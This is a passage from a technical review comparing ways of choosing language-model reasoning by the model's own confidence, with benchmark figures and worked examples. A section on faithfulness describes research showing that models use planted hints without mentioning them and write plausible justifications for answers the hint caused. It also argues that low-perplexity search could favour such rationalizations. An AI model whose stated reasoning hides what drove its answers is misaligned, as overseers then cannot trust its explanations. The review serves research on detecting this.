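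One question is how much 16 glasses cost when a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The greedy path gave $60 immediately, with a gap of 0.029. A path that began with a less likely token included the calculation and reached the right answer, $64, with a gap of 0.994.

The table gives accuracy for PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, on the first 100 questions of GSM8K.

| How the path was chosen | Accuracy |
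|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% |
| Highest total probability of ten paths | 37% |
| Lowest perplexity of ten paths | 51% |
| Highest answer confidence of ten paths | 72% |

Answer confidence did far better than perplexity here, but it may mostly have separated paths that contained reasoning from paths that contained only a guess. Of the paths with the highest answer confidence, 88% contained a chain of thought. Current models usually reason before they answer, so separating these two kinds of path is less useful now.

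A more relevant test added a prompt that asked for reasoning and compared the method with majority voting, using ten paths for each. On the GSM8K test set, choosing the most confident path scored 40.2% with Mistral-7B and 78.6% with PaLM-2 Large, while voting scored 39.4% and 85.3%. Choosing the answer whose paths had the highest total confidence scored 48.4% and 87.0%. Some of that gain over voting may come from forcing the paths to start with different tokens, since the majority vote used ordinary random samples.

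### Self-certainty and majority voting

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with majority voting on the same sampled responses. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of mathematics problems and one set that asks for the output of Python programs. Averaged over small and large sample sizes, majority voting scored 56.15%, choosing the response with the highest self-certainty scored 52.71%, and taking the first usable answer scored 47.94%.

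Self-certainty was more useful as a way to weight votes. They ranked the $N$ responses from most to least certain and gave the response in place $r$

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes. If $p$ is 0, this is ordinary majority voting, and if $p$ is very large, the most certain response decides the result. In the earlier example with five traces for the canteen problem, the most confident trace answers 10, the next three answer 9, and the last answers 6. With $p$ at 2, the right answer wins by 29 votes to 25. With $p$ at 3, it loses by 99 to 125.

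The best of the four settings, $p = 1.2$, averaged 56.51%, less than 0.4 points above majority voting with the same compute. Because the four settings were compared on the same test questions, the gain could be smaller on new questions.

The noise problem that Dalal and colleagues describe for steps can also affect whole traces. On MATH, Kang and colleagues chose the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 responses to 32.9% with 64. When a wrong answer appears only once, its average is based on a single response, so one overconfident response can be enough for it to be chosen.

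Perplexity did no better. On a recent set of mathematics problems, self-certainty was the only measure that kept improving up to 64 responses, while the others levelled off or declined after 16. On programming problems, where voting doesn't work, choosing responses by self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both models tested. Whole-trace confidence is probably most useful on tasks like these.

### Weak stretches in long traces

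Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per problem, so a whole-trace average may hide a passage where the reasoning broke down. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a local score works better. At each position, it averages the negative log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. Much like self-certainty, this average is high when one token has nearly all the probability.

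They tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on four mathematics competitions, and also tested three of them on graduate-level science questions. For each question they sampled 512 traces, kept the most confident 10%, and took a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 23 combinations of model and test set.

| Part of the trace scored | Average accuracy |
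|---|---|
| None (majority vote over all 512 traces) | 83.0% |
| Whole trace | 83.9% |
| Least confident 2,048 tokens in a row | 84.4% |
| Least confident 1,024 tokens in a row | 84.0% |
| Least confident 512 tokens in a row | 83.5% |
| First 10% of the trace | 81.9% |
| Last 10% of the trace | 84.6% |

Confidence over the weakest long stretch was a slightly better guide than confidence over the whole trace, but the advantage disappeared as the window got shorter. Even the shortest window was longer than the 300-token maximum that Legrand and colleagues set for a step. The differences are small, and most of the test sets have only about 30 questions.

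The result for the first 10% of each trace is the most relevant to step-level search. With the same kind of score and the same vote, accuracy was lower than with no score. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME24, the first tenth of a trace is about 2,300 tokens, which would cover many steps. Legrand and colleagues found that self-certainty worked best at early steps, but their models wrote much shorter solutions, and they used it to choose between continuations of one trace. Part of the loss could also come from voting with only 51 traces. Fu and colleagues don't report a vote over a random 10% of traces, which would help test this.

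Individual results include large gains and losses that the averages don't show. On one competition, filtering by whole-trace confidence raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered the largest GPT-OSS model's from 92.9% to 80.3%, because some of the GPT-OSS model's wrong answers had high confidence. Filtering that model's traces by their least confident 2,048-token stretch gave 92.0%, which avoided most of the loss. Weighting votes by confidence without discarding any traces gave the same average as plain voting, so the benefit depends on this risky filtering.

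The benefit may also require very large samples. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) later tested similar scores with 128 traces per question. The scores barely changed the result of majority voting except when they were used to discard 90% of the traces, and this filtering worked less well than it had earlier with 512 traces per question.

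Local confidence can also save computation. In another version of the method, the model first completes 16 traces to set a threshold, then stops any later trace whose recent confidence falls below it. On AIME24, the DeepSeek model reached 92.5% accuracy this way, compared with 86.7% for majority voting, and used 78% fewer tokens. Stopping weak traces saved 57% of the tokens. The rest of the saving came from ending the sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agreed, which majority voting could do too.

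*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) did find a useful signal at the start of a response, though on a different task. GPT-4o-mini argued for and against the merits of student essays, and a second model rated the arguments. In three of four combinations of role and essay set, the best predictor of the overall rating was the range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens. In the fourth, it was the median log-probability over the whole response. But the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.38, and they would probably be weaker on new essays, because the paper reports the best of many statistics tried.

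### The perplexity of a written justification

Perplexity can also score the model's reasons for preferring one finished answer. In *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model writes and revises five candidate answers, then chooses one and explains the choice. The system computes the perplexity of the explanation and adds that perplexity and the choice to the prompt for another round of selection.

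Tang and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The first choice was right on 141. Repeating the selection with perplexity in the prompt raised the total to 148 after one round and 150 after three. Without perplexity, the total fell in the first round and was 143 after three.

The gain from perplexity is therefore about seven questions, or 1.4 points. It may be only three questions, because another table in the paper implies 147 right answers for repeated selection without perplexity. The component tests don't include a majority vote over the five candidates. They also provide little evidence about the perplexity of reasoning steps, since an explanation of a choice comes after the reasoning is finished.

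### Sampling whole traces by their likelihood

A search over steps could avoid some bad early choices if it judged each step by the complete traces it leads to. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by sampling from a sharpened version of the model's distribution over whole traces. The method raises each trace's probability to a power $\alpha$, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability heavily toward the traces that were already likely.

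Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but separately at each token. The two procedures can rank two steps in opposite orders. Suppose step A has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same ending, giving one trace at 0.4. Step B has a probability of 0.6 but leads to three equally likely endings, giving three traces at 0.2 each.

| Sampling method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
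|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Sharpening the next step, $\alpha = 4$ | 16% | 84% |
| Sharpening whole traces, $\alpha = 4$ | 84% | 16% |

Suppose step A leads to one trace with probability 0.4, and step B leads to three traces with probability 0.2 each. Sharpening the next-step probabilities by raising them to the fourth power favors B, because $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ is larger than $0.4^4 = 0.0256$. A search that picks the most likely next step would also choose B. Sharpening the whole-trace probabilities favors A, because $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ is larger than $3 \times 0.2^4 = 0.0048$.

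This preference for A makes sense if the three endings of B are conflicting guesses, but it is a mistake if they are three wordings of the same correct solution. Holtzman and colleagues found the same mistake in multiple-choice questions.

Nobody can list all possible traces, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new text $x'$ in place of the old text $x$ with probability

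$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a text and $q$ is the probability of proposing one text as a rewrite of the other. After ten attempts, the model writes the next block. A rewrite can start near the beginning, so this method can repair a bad start, which best-of-N can't.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with this method. But lowering the temperature to 0.25 gave 69.0%, so only 5.8 points of the improvement came from judging whole traces. For two other models, the gains over low temperature were 7.8 and 3.0 points. On a set of programming problems, the gains were between 6 and 15 points.

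The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compare it with reinforcement learning but not with a majority vote over eight or nine traces, so we don't know whether it beats voting when both generate about the same number of tokens. They also found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate $\alpha$, and they acknowledge that maximizing likelihood isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

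Later work has reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that samples several texts in parallel, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test set. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that whole-trace sharpening changes the model's choices mainly at a few clusters of high-entropy tokens, so they concentrate the rewriting there.

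The gains don't seem to extend to hard problems with a weak model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, whole-trace sharpening scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and below greedy decoding at 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. Across both sets, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Kang and colleagues found the same weakness in perplexity, since models assign high probability to repetitive text.

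### Judging a step by removing it

Cui and colleagues judge a single step by deleting it and measuring how the perplexity of the whole trace changes. If perplexity rises sharply, they treat the step as important. In the canteen problem, for example, deleting the step that finds 36 students present leaves the number 36 unexplained in the next calculation.

The method shortens worked examples and training data. Four of five models kept about the same accuracy on simple algebra problems when the examples were cut from seven steps to four.

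To justify the approach, they removed random steps from the examples in the prompt and compared the perplexity of the model's reasoning with the model's accuracy. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on three kinds of mathematics problem, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.997. These are much stronger than any correlation for individual steps, but each data point is an average over many problems with the same prompt. Such averages can show which prompt works better even if perplexity is a poor guide to any one response.

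Because the method measures how much the reasoning relies on a step, it can rate a faulty step as important. This can happen when one step falsely claims that 30 students are in the classroom and the next step subtracts 30 from 40.

### One entropy score at both levels

The nearest to a direct comparison is *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026), which uses entropy both to choose among finished traces and to steer unfinished ones.

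The paper's method for choosing among finished traces, intrinsic selection, takes the median entropy of the tokens near the end of each trace and picks the trace with the lowest value. Judging by the paper's explanation, the window's length is the square root of the average trace length in tokens, divided by the average entropy. With traces averaging 10,000 tokens and an entropy of 0.2, it would cover the last 500 tokens.

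With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, intrinsic selection averaged 44.1% over seven sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, compared with 46.0% for majority voting and 38.8% for a single trace. Voting was 5 to 12 points better on the three AIME sets, and selection was 3 to 5 points better on the other four. When the average is weighted by the number of questions in each set, selection was ahead by one point.

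Intrinsic particle filtering selects among unfinished traces. The model writes 16 traces in parallel, in steps of 128 tokens. At about a fifth of the steps, the method resamples, and it tends to copy traces with low recent entropy and drop those with high recent entropy. Unlike best-of-N, this moves computation to promising traces before they are finished.

The comparison used the hardest quarter of three AIME sets, with 16 traces in every case. The table's figure for a random trace is the average accuracy of all the finished traces.

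| Use of entropy and final choice | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random trace | 17.0% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| None, majority vote | 21.4% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| Finished traces only | 25.0% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| Steps only, random trace | 22.8% | 8.3% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| Steps, then majority vote | 28.6% | 10.7% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Steps and finished traces | 25.0% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 19.1% |

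Using entropy only for steps scored one point higher on average than using it only for finished traces. A quarter of an AIME set is seven or eight questions, so one point is about a fifth of a question over all three sets, which is too little to show which level is better. Using entropy at both levels did better than using it at either alone, which suggests the two uses may complement each other, but this result rests on the same few questions.

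The difference was clearer on 100 hard medical conversations, where a larger model graded responses against criteria written by experts. Steering the steps raised a small medical model's average score by 8.7% relative to a single response, while choosing a finished response by entropy lowered it by 1.5%. Giannone and colleagues suggest that the most confident response often leaves out things the criteria require. So whole-trace confidence isn't always more reliable, even with the same model and the same basic signal.

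The comparison still involves more than a change from steps to whole traces. The score for finished traces is a median over the end of the trace, including the answer, while the score for steps uses recent tokens and depends on how the 16 traces compare with each other. The step score is also used repeatedly to resample traces, with many kept, while the finished-trace score is used once to select a single trace.

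Two other experiments control for more variables but have different limitations. Fu and colleagues applied one score to different parts of a trace, but they chose only after every trace was finished. Chegini and Feizi used one likelihood score for both short chunks and finished traces, but the score came from a larger model.

None of these studies compares using a model's own perplexity to choose steps with using it to choose finished traces, with the same model, problems and token budget. The evidence that confidence helps with finished traces comes mostly from self-certainty and similar scores, usually combined with a vote, so it doesn't show that perplexity becomes reliable once a trace is complete.

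## Does choosing low perplexity favour fluent but unfaithful reasoning?

Researchers use "unfaithful" for two faults. Sometimes it means the reasoning is unsound, with contradictions or unjustified leaps. In the stricter sense, it means the written reasoning doesn't reflect what determined the answer. Suppose the canteen problem comes with a note that a teacher thinks the answer is 9. A model could answer 9 because of the note and then write a correct derivation, which would be sound but unfaithful in the stricter sense. Another model could work from the false premise that 30 students are in the classroom, state that premise in its reasoning and answer 10. Its reasoning would be faithful but unsound.

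A search guided by perplexity could favour reasoning that is fluent but poor, or reasoning that misreports its causes. There is a fair amount of evidence about the first fault, but very little about the second.

### Likely text that is short, dull or repetitive

The worry that selecting for high probability can favour bad text is older than chain-of-thought reasoning. In machine translation, Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that a model's most likely translation was often empty. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2020 that the most likely continuations of a passage were often dull and repetitive.

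Later models have made the problem less severe, and greedy decoding now works well enough on mathematics to be a standard baseline. But both faults remain in milder forms, and which one appears depends on how the score treats length. Huang and colleagues found that total log-probability sometimes selected short responses that left out useful reasoning. With an average such as perplexity, a model can instead improve its score by repeating itself.

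Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, found a case of repetition in Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model. They sampled 16 traces per problem and measured each trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely tokens. In one of the most confident traces, the model correctly works out that three howls last two minutes in total, then writes "We'll produce answer" and similar phrases for about 8,000 characters. Choosing low perplexity also favours loops like this, as well as steps that restate the question.

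The solution before the loop is sound, so this trace is wasteful but not wrong. Across six benchmarks, the most confident tenth of this model's traces were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for all its traces, but a model judge rated the reasoning in the confident traces lower, at 69.7 out of 100 against 77.4.

### Are the most confident traces better reasoned?

Pathak and colleagues also compared the most confident of the 16 traces with a random one from the other 15. They did this for 50 questions from each benchmark, with nine models. GPT-4o-mini rated each trace for consistency, flow, usefulness and factual grounding.

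| Model | Most confident trace | Random trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 69.9 | 62.3 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.2 | 79.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5 | 70.0 | +3.5 |
| Phi-4 | 78.7 | 76.5 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 61.6 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.9 | 74.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 73.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 29.4 | 41.8 | −12.3 |
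| Phi-4-Reasoning | 60.6 | 74.0 | −13.4 |

Choosing by confidence improved the reasoning of four models and worsened that of five, with an average change of −2.6 points. So confident traces are not consistently better or worse reasoned, though the effect for a particular model can be large. This is better evidence than the biology cases that Dalal and colleagues examined, because here the judge measured quality separately from confidence. In the biology cases, the wrong traces had low perplexity partly because the search had selected for it.

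The test still concerns finished traces, and a step-level search would stop some loops before they grew so long. The score also isn't perplexity, although a related ranking of the nine models barely changed when Pathak and colleagues used average log-probability instead. One of the judge's four ratings is called "faithfulness", but it measures internal consistency, so the results don't show what determined the answers.

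The judge is itself a language model and may give higher marks to text it can easily predict. If so, its ratings would share the bias they were supposed to correct, and so would prompted correctness checks. In this study, the judge gave low marks to highly predictable loops, so it didn't simply reward low perplexity. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings on a five-point scale 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

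Pathak and colleagues warn that the judge may still favour reasoning that is easier for it to read, and their overall agreement figures don't isolate steps that are fluent but false. The judge also saw the correct answer, which makes errors easier to find but wouldn't be available to a judge guiding a search.

### Cutting the links between steps

If confidence tracked an argument's logic, hiding the earlier steps from the scoring model should make the score much less useful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this with three models on five sets of mathematics, science and logic problems. They sampled ten traces per question and selected the most confident one, then recalculated the scores after disrupting the reasoning in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of the selected traces, averaged over the five sets and three confidence measures (log-likelihood, entropy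 and self-certainty).

| How they computed the score | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| Each step without the earlier steps | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Each step without the earlier steps or the question | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| With the sentences in random order | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| With a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

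Hiding the earlier steps lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. Shuffling the sentences lowered it by only half a point, although a shuffled argument makes little sense. Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mostly measure local fluency and how typical the text is.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the averages suggest. In some cases, selecting the most confident trace had no advantage to lose. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a random trace from Phi was right 23.9% of the time and the most confident one 21.7%. Qwen's selected traces were already right on 95.6% of MATH500, where almost any selection method would do well.

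The drops were larger in some cases where accuracy had more room to fall. Hiding the earlier steps lowered Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 52.0% to 45.5% and Llama's on MATH500 from 46.2% to 39.4%. In these cases, the scores did seem to depend on information from earlier in the trace.

A score can also detect some errors without using the earlier steps. For example, "36 − 27 = 8" is wrong whatever came before it. A score that doesn't account for the links between steps could therefore still measure more than fluency.

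The paper's figures also need some caution. Average accuracy on GSM8K is about 33% in one table and about 90% for selection by self-certainty in another. Kim and Kim report that their new score, which subtracts half of the confidence a step would have without its context, improves selection. But in their table, it does slightly worse than self-certainty on all five problem sets when the traces are intact.

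A short wrong answer can also receive a higher confidence score than a longer correct one. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a question about a story in which a character moves a logbook from an aircraft's passenger cabin to the cockpit. The models had to say where someone else would look for it. QwQ-32B gave a short, wrong answer and scored 1.000, while an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned at length, answered correctly and scored 0.535. The score measures how stable the reasoning is when the model resamples it, rather than perplexity, and the example compares two different models, so it only illustrates how this could happen with perplexity.

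### Memorized phrases and wrong tokens

A wrong token can be likely because it often follows similar words in the model's training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for this in OLMo 2, a model with openly searchable training data. At each position, they took the 20 tokens that the model rated most likely and counted how often each one followed the immediately preceding words in the training text. The local memorization score is

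$$M_{\text{local}} = \rho\left(\{p_i\}_{i=1}^{20},\ \{f_i\}_{i=1}^{20}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for candidate $i$, $f_i$ is the count, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Two similar scores measure how often the candidates appear in the training text together with influential words from the question or from the model's earlier output.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier output and 0.03 for the question. The 5 apparently came from a common phrase rather than from counting.

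Li and colleagues used word problems, formulas, counting and the capitalization of book titles. They also made unusual versions of each task, for example by writing numbers in base 2. For each version, they took 200 solutions with wrong answers, used a PRM to find the first faulty step, and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens in it. The local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. This share was 67% on ordinary word problems and 47% on the unusual versions.

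These shares don't prove that familiar phrases caused the errors. The dominant source is only the largest of three correlations, and the local source might also dominate for many correct tokens. Using the scores to find errors gives better evidence. In a faulty step, the token with the highest memorization score was one of the wrong tokens 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token.

Correct steps had higher memorization scores than faulty ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual problems. If memorized wording also has low perplexity, low perplexity should be a better sign of correctness on ordinary problems than on unusual ones. That would fit the finding by Ma and colleagues that perplexity separates steps less well on harder problems.

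However, the link to perplexity is indirect, because the memorization score depends on the order of the 20 candidates, while perplexity depends on the probability of the chosen one. A token with a probability of only 0.3 can have a high memorization score if the other candidates also follow the frequencies in the training text.

### Steering towards neglected results

Fluent steps can also be true but useless. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Improving LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zhao and Ren, 2025) describes a model working on a puzzle about family relationships. The model concludes twice that Beatrice is Dan's cousin, leaves several earlier results unused, and then invents a relationship to reach an answer.

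Their search keeps three partial traces and samples two continuations of each. It scores traces by total log-probability, with two changes. The first adds a bonus when the new step attends more to neglected steps, as measured by the model's attention weights. A step counts as neglected if it is the most recent one, or if no later step has a conclusion with similar wording. The second rejects a new step whose conclusion mostly repeats an earlier one.

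The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

| Method | FOLIO | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| Majority vote over six traces | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Search by likelihood alone | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| Likelihood and novelty | 45.1% | 32.1% |
| Likelihood and neglected steps | 42.6% | 32.5% |
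| Likelihood and both changes | 46.6% | 33.6% |

The two changes together added 5.4 points on FOLIO and 3.2 on MMLU-Pro. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had 204 and 280 questions, so these gains amount to 11 and 9 more correct answers. The full search also produced shorter solutions, but on FOLIO it did no better than a majority vote over six traces.

These results suggest that selecting steps by likelihood alone lets through repetitive or poorly connected ones. The gains show that simple rules about relevance and repetition can improve on likelihood alone, even without checking whether a step is correct. The gain might differ with perplexity, because total log-probability penalizes long steps and perplexity doesn't. In Guided by Gut, which uses the inverse of perplexity, the novelty term added only 1.4 points.

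Searching by likelihood alone also helped slightly here, giving five more right answers than a single trace on each test set. The worry about fluency might have led one to expect a loss.

### How researchers test what determined an answer

None of this evidence concerns faithfulness in the strict sense. Researchers can't identify a model's reasons just by reading its text, so they test for faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

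One way to test whether reasoning is faithful is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a note favouring one of the options. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the note, its written reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and found that models often wrote plausible justifications for answers that the hint had caused. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length also often used hints without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to open-weight reasoning models, on the grounds that nobody had systematically compared model families.

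The other method is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If a model already answers 9 to the canteen problem after "One tenth of 40 is 4", the remaining steps probably didn't determine the answer. Other versions insert a mistake or paraphrase the text.

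Neither method fully tests faithfulness. The written reasoning can include one hint and omit other influences on the answer. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, since it may describe how the model reached the answer internally. Reasoning that affects the answer can also be unfaithful.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes perplexity as a simple baseline in a comparison of eleven methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning traces. Most of the other methods edit the reasoning, look for signals in the model's token-level scores or ask a language model to judge the trace.

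### Why confidence can miss a rationalization

Perplexity measures how probable the words in a reasoning trace were, not whether they affected the answer. Suppose two traces each have a perplexity of 1.2 and end in the answer 9. The table gives the probability of that answer with and without each trace in the model's context.

| | Perplexity of the trace | Probability of 9 without the trace | Probability of 9 with the trace |
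|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Trace 2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The first trace barely changed the answer, while the second changed it a lot. Both traces have the same perplexity, so telling them apart requires a second calculation without the trace. That calculation shows only whether the trace affected the answer, not whether the trace mentions every cause of the answer.

Selecting for low perplexity might make unfaithful reasoning more common. If a teacher's note has already determined the model's answer, a conventional derivation of that answer may be easy for the model to predict. A sentence such as "I'm choosing 9 because the note says so" is unusual in a worked solution and may have a lower probability. A search that compared the two would then tend to drop the version that mentions the note.

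Choosing low perplexity could also work against unfaithful reasoning. When a hint points to a wrong answer, the model may need an awkward leap to justify that answer, and the leap could raise the perplexity of the rationalization. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and the kind of hint.

No published experiment appears to have measured faithfulness in this sense before and after selection by confidence, so the claim that low-perplexity search favours unfaithful reasoning is an inference from how the score works. Pathak and colleagues make this kind of comparison, but they measure consistency, not faithfulness.

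The final answer also depends partly on which candidates the score rejected during the search, and the surviving trace doesn't include them. This is true of any scorer, even a perfect one.

### Training a model on its own confidence

Fine-tuning a model with its own confidence as the reward shows what happens when selection for confidence becomes much stronger. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using self-certainty, entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Rewarding average log-probability directly rewards low perplexity. Most of the base models, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, improved for about 20 training steps and then got worse.

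The early gain may have had little to do with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues sorted one model's answers to MATH500 by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The model gained 28 properly formatted right answers in the first 20 steps, but its total right answers fell by two. By step 40, that total had fallen by another 28. The paper gives the final total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so the paper seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.

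Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" also became less common. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues think that this first stops the model from hesitating too much and later makes it settle on an answer too soon. A model that already had extensive mathematical training kept improving, so the decline isn't inevitable, at least over the length of these experiments.

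He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards that need no correct answers. Performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps even with the most stable settings they found. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, and rewarding average log-probability or low entropy led to repetition, both old problems with likely text. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

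The mathematics explains why this training can strengthen errors. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi$. With reward $r$, the best possible model under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward is the response's log-probability under the original model, this becomes

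$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

This is the same sharpening that Karan and Du achieved by sampling, and a $\beta$ of 1/3 gives their usual power of 4. Training can repeat this, because the sharpened model can supply the next round of rewards. Each round favours the solution that is already more probable, whether or not it is right. Suppose a wrong solution has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With a $\beta$ of 1, and each round starting from the previous round's model, the wrong solution's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96.

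He and colleagues saw this amplification when they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the kind of answer it started with, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In another experiment, training on problems where the most confident answer was usually wrong still helped the model solve two other problems. They also found that training on small sets of problems could avoid collapse.

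The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) argues that rewards based on a model's confidence work only when the model already gives good solutions substantial probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the task. The risk is probably greater for open-ended writing, where *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding confidence pushes models towards common, formulaic phrases.

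### How hard a search presses

A search over a few samples applies much less pressure than training does, because it leaves the model unchanged and can choose only from what the model generates. If 1% of candidates are repetitive loops, a set of four includes a loop 3.9% of the time, so the search can choose one at most that often, even if loops always score best. Training has no such limit, because every update can make loops more common in the next set of samples.

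The reply is strongest for a single choice, such as best-of-N with a small N. A step-level search repeats the choice at each step, so small risks add up. Over ten rounds with four candidates each, the chance that at least one candidate is a loop rises to 33%. If the search keeps a loop, the model may also become more likely to continue it, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Legrand and colleagues saw this kind of decline without any training when they chose by self-certainty at every step rather than only the first few. Selection pressure in a search therefore depends on both the number of candidates and the number of choices, so a search with few candidates per step can still apply strong pressure if it runs for enough steps.
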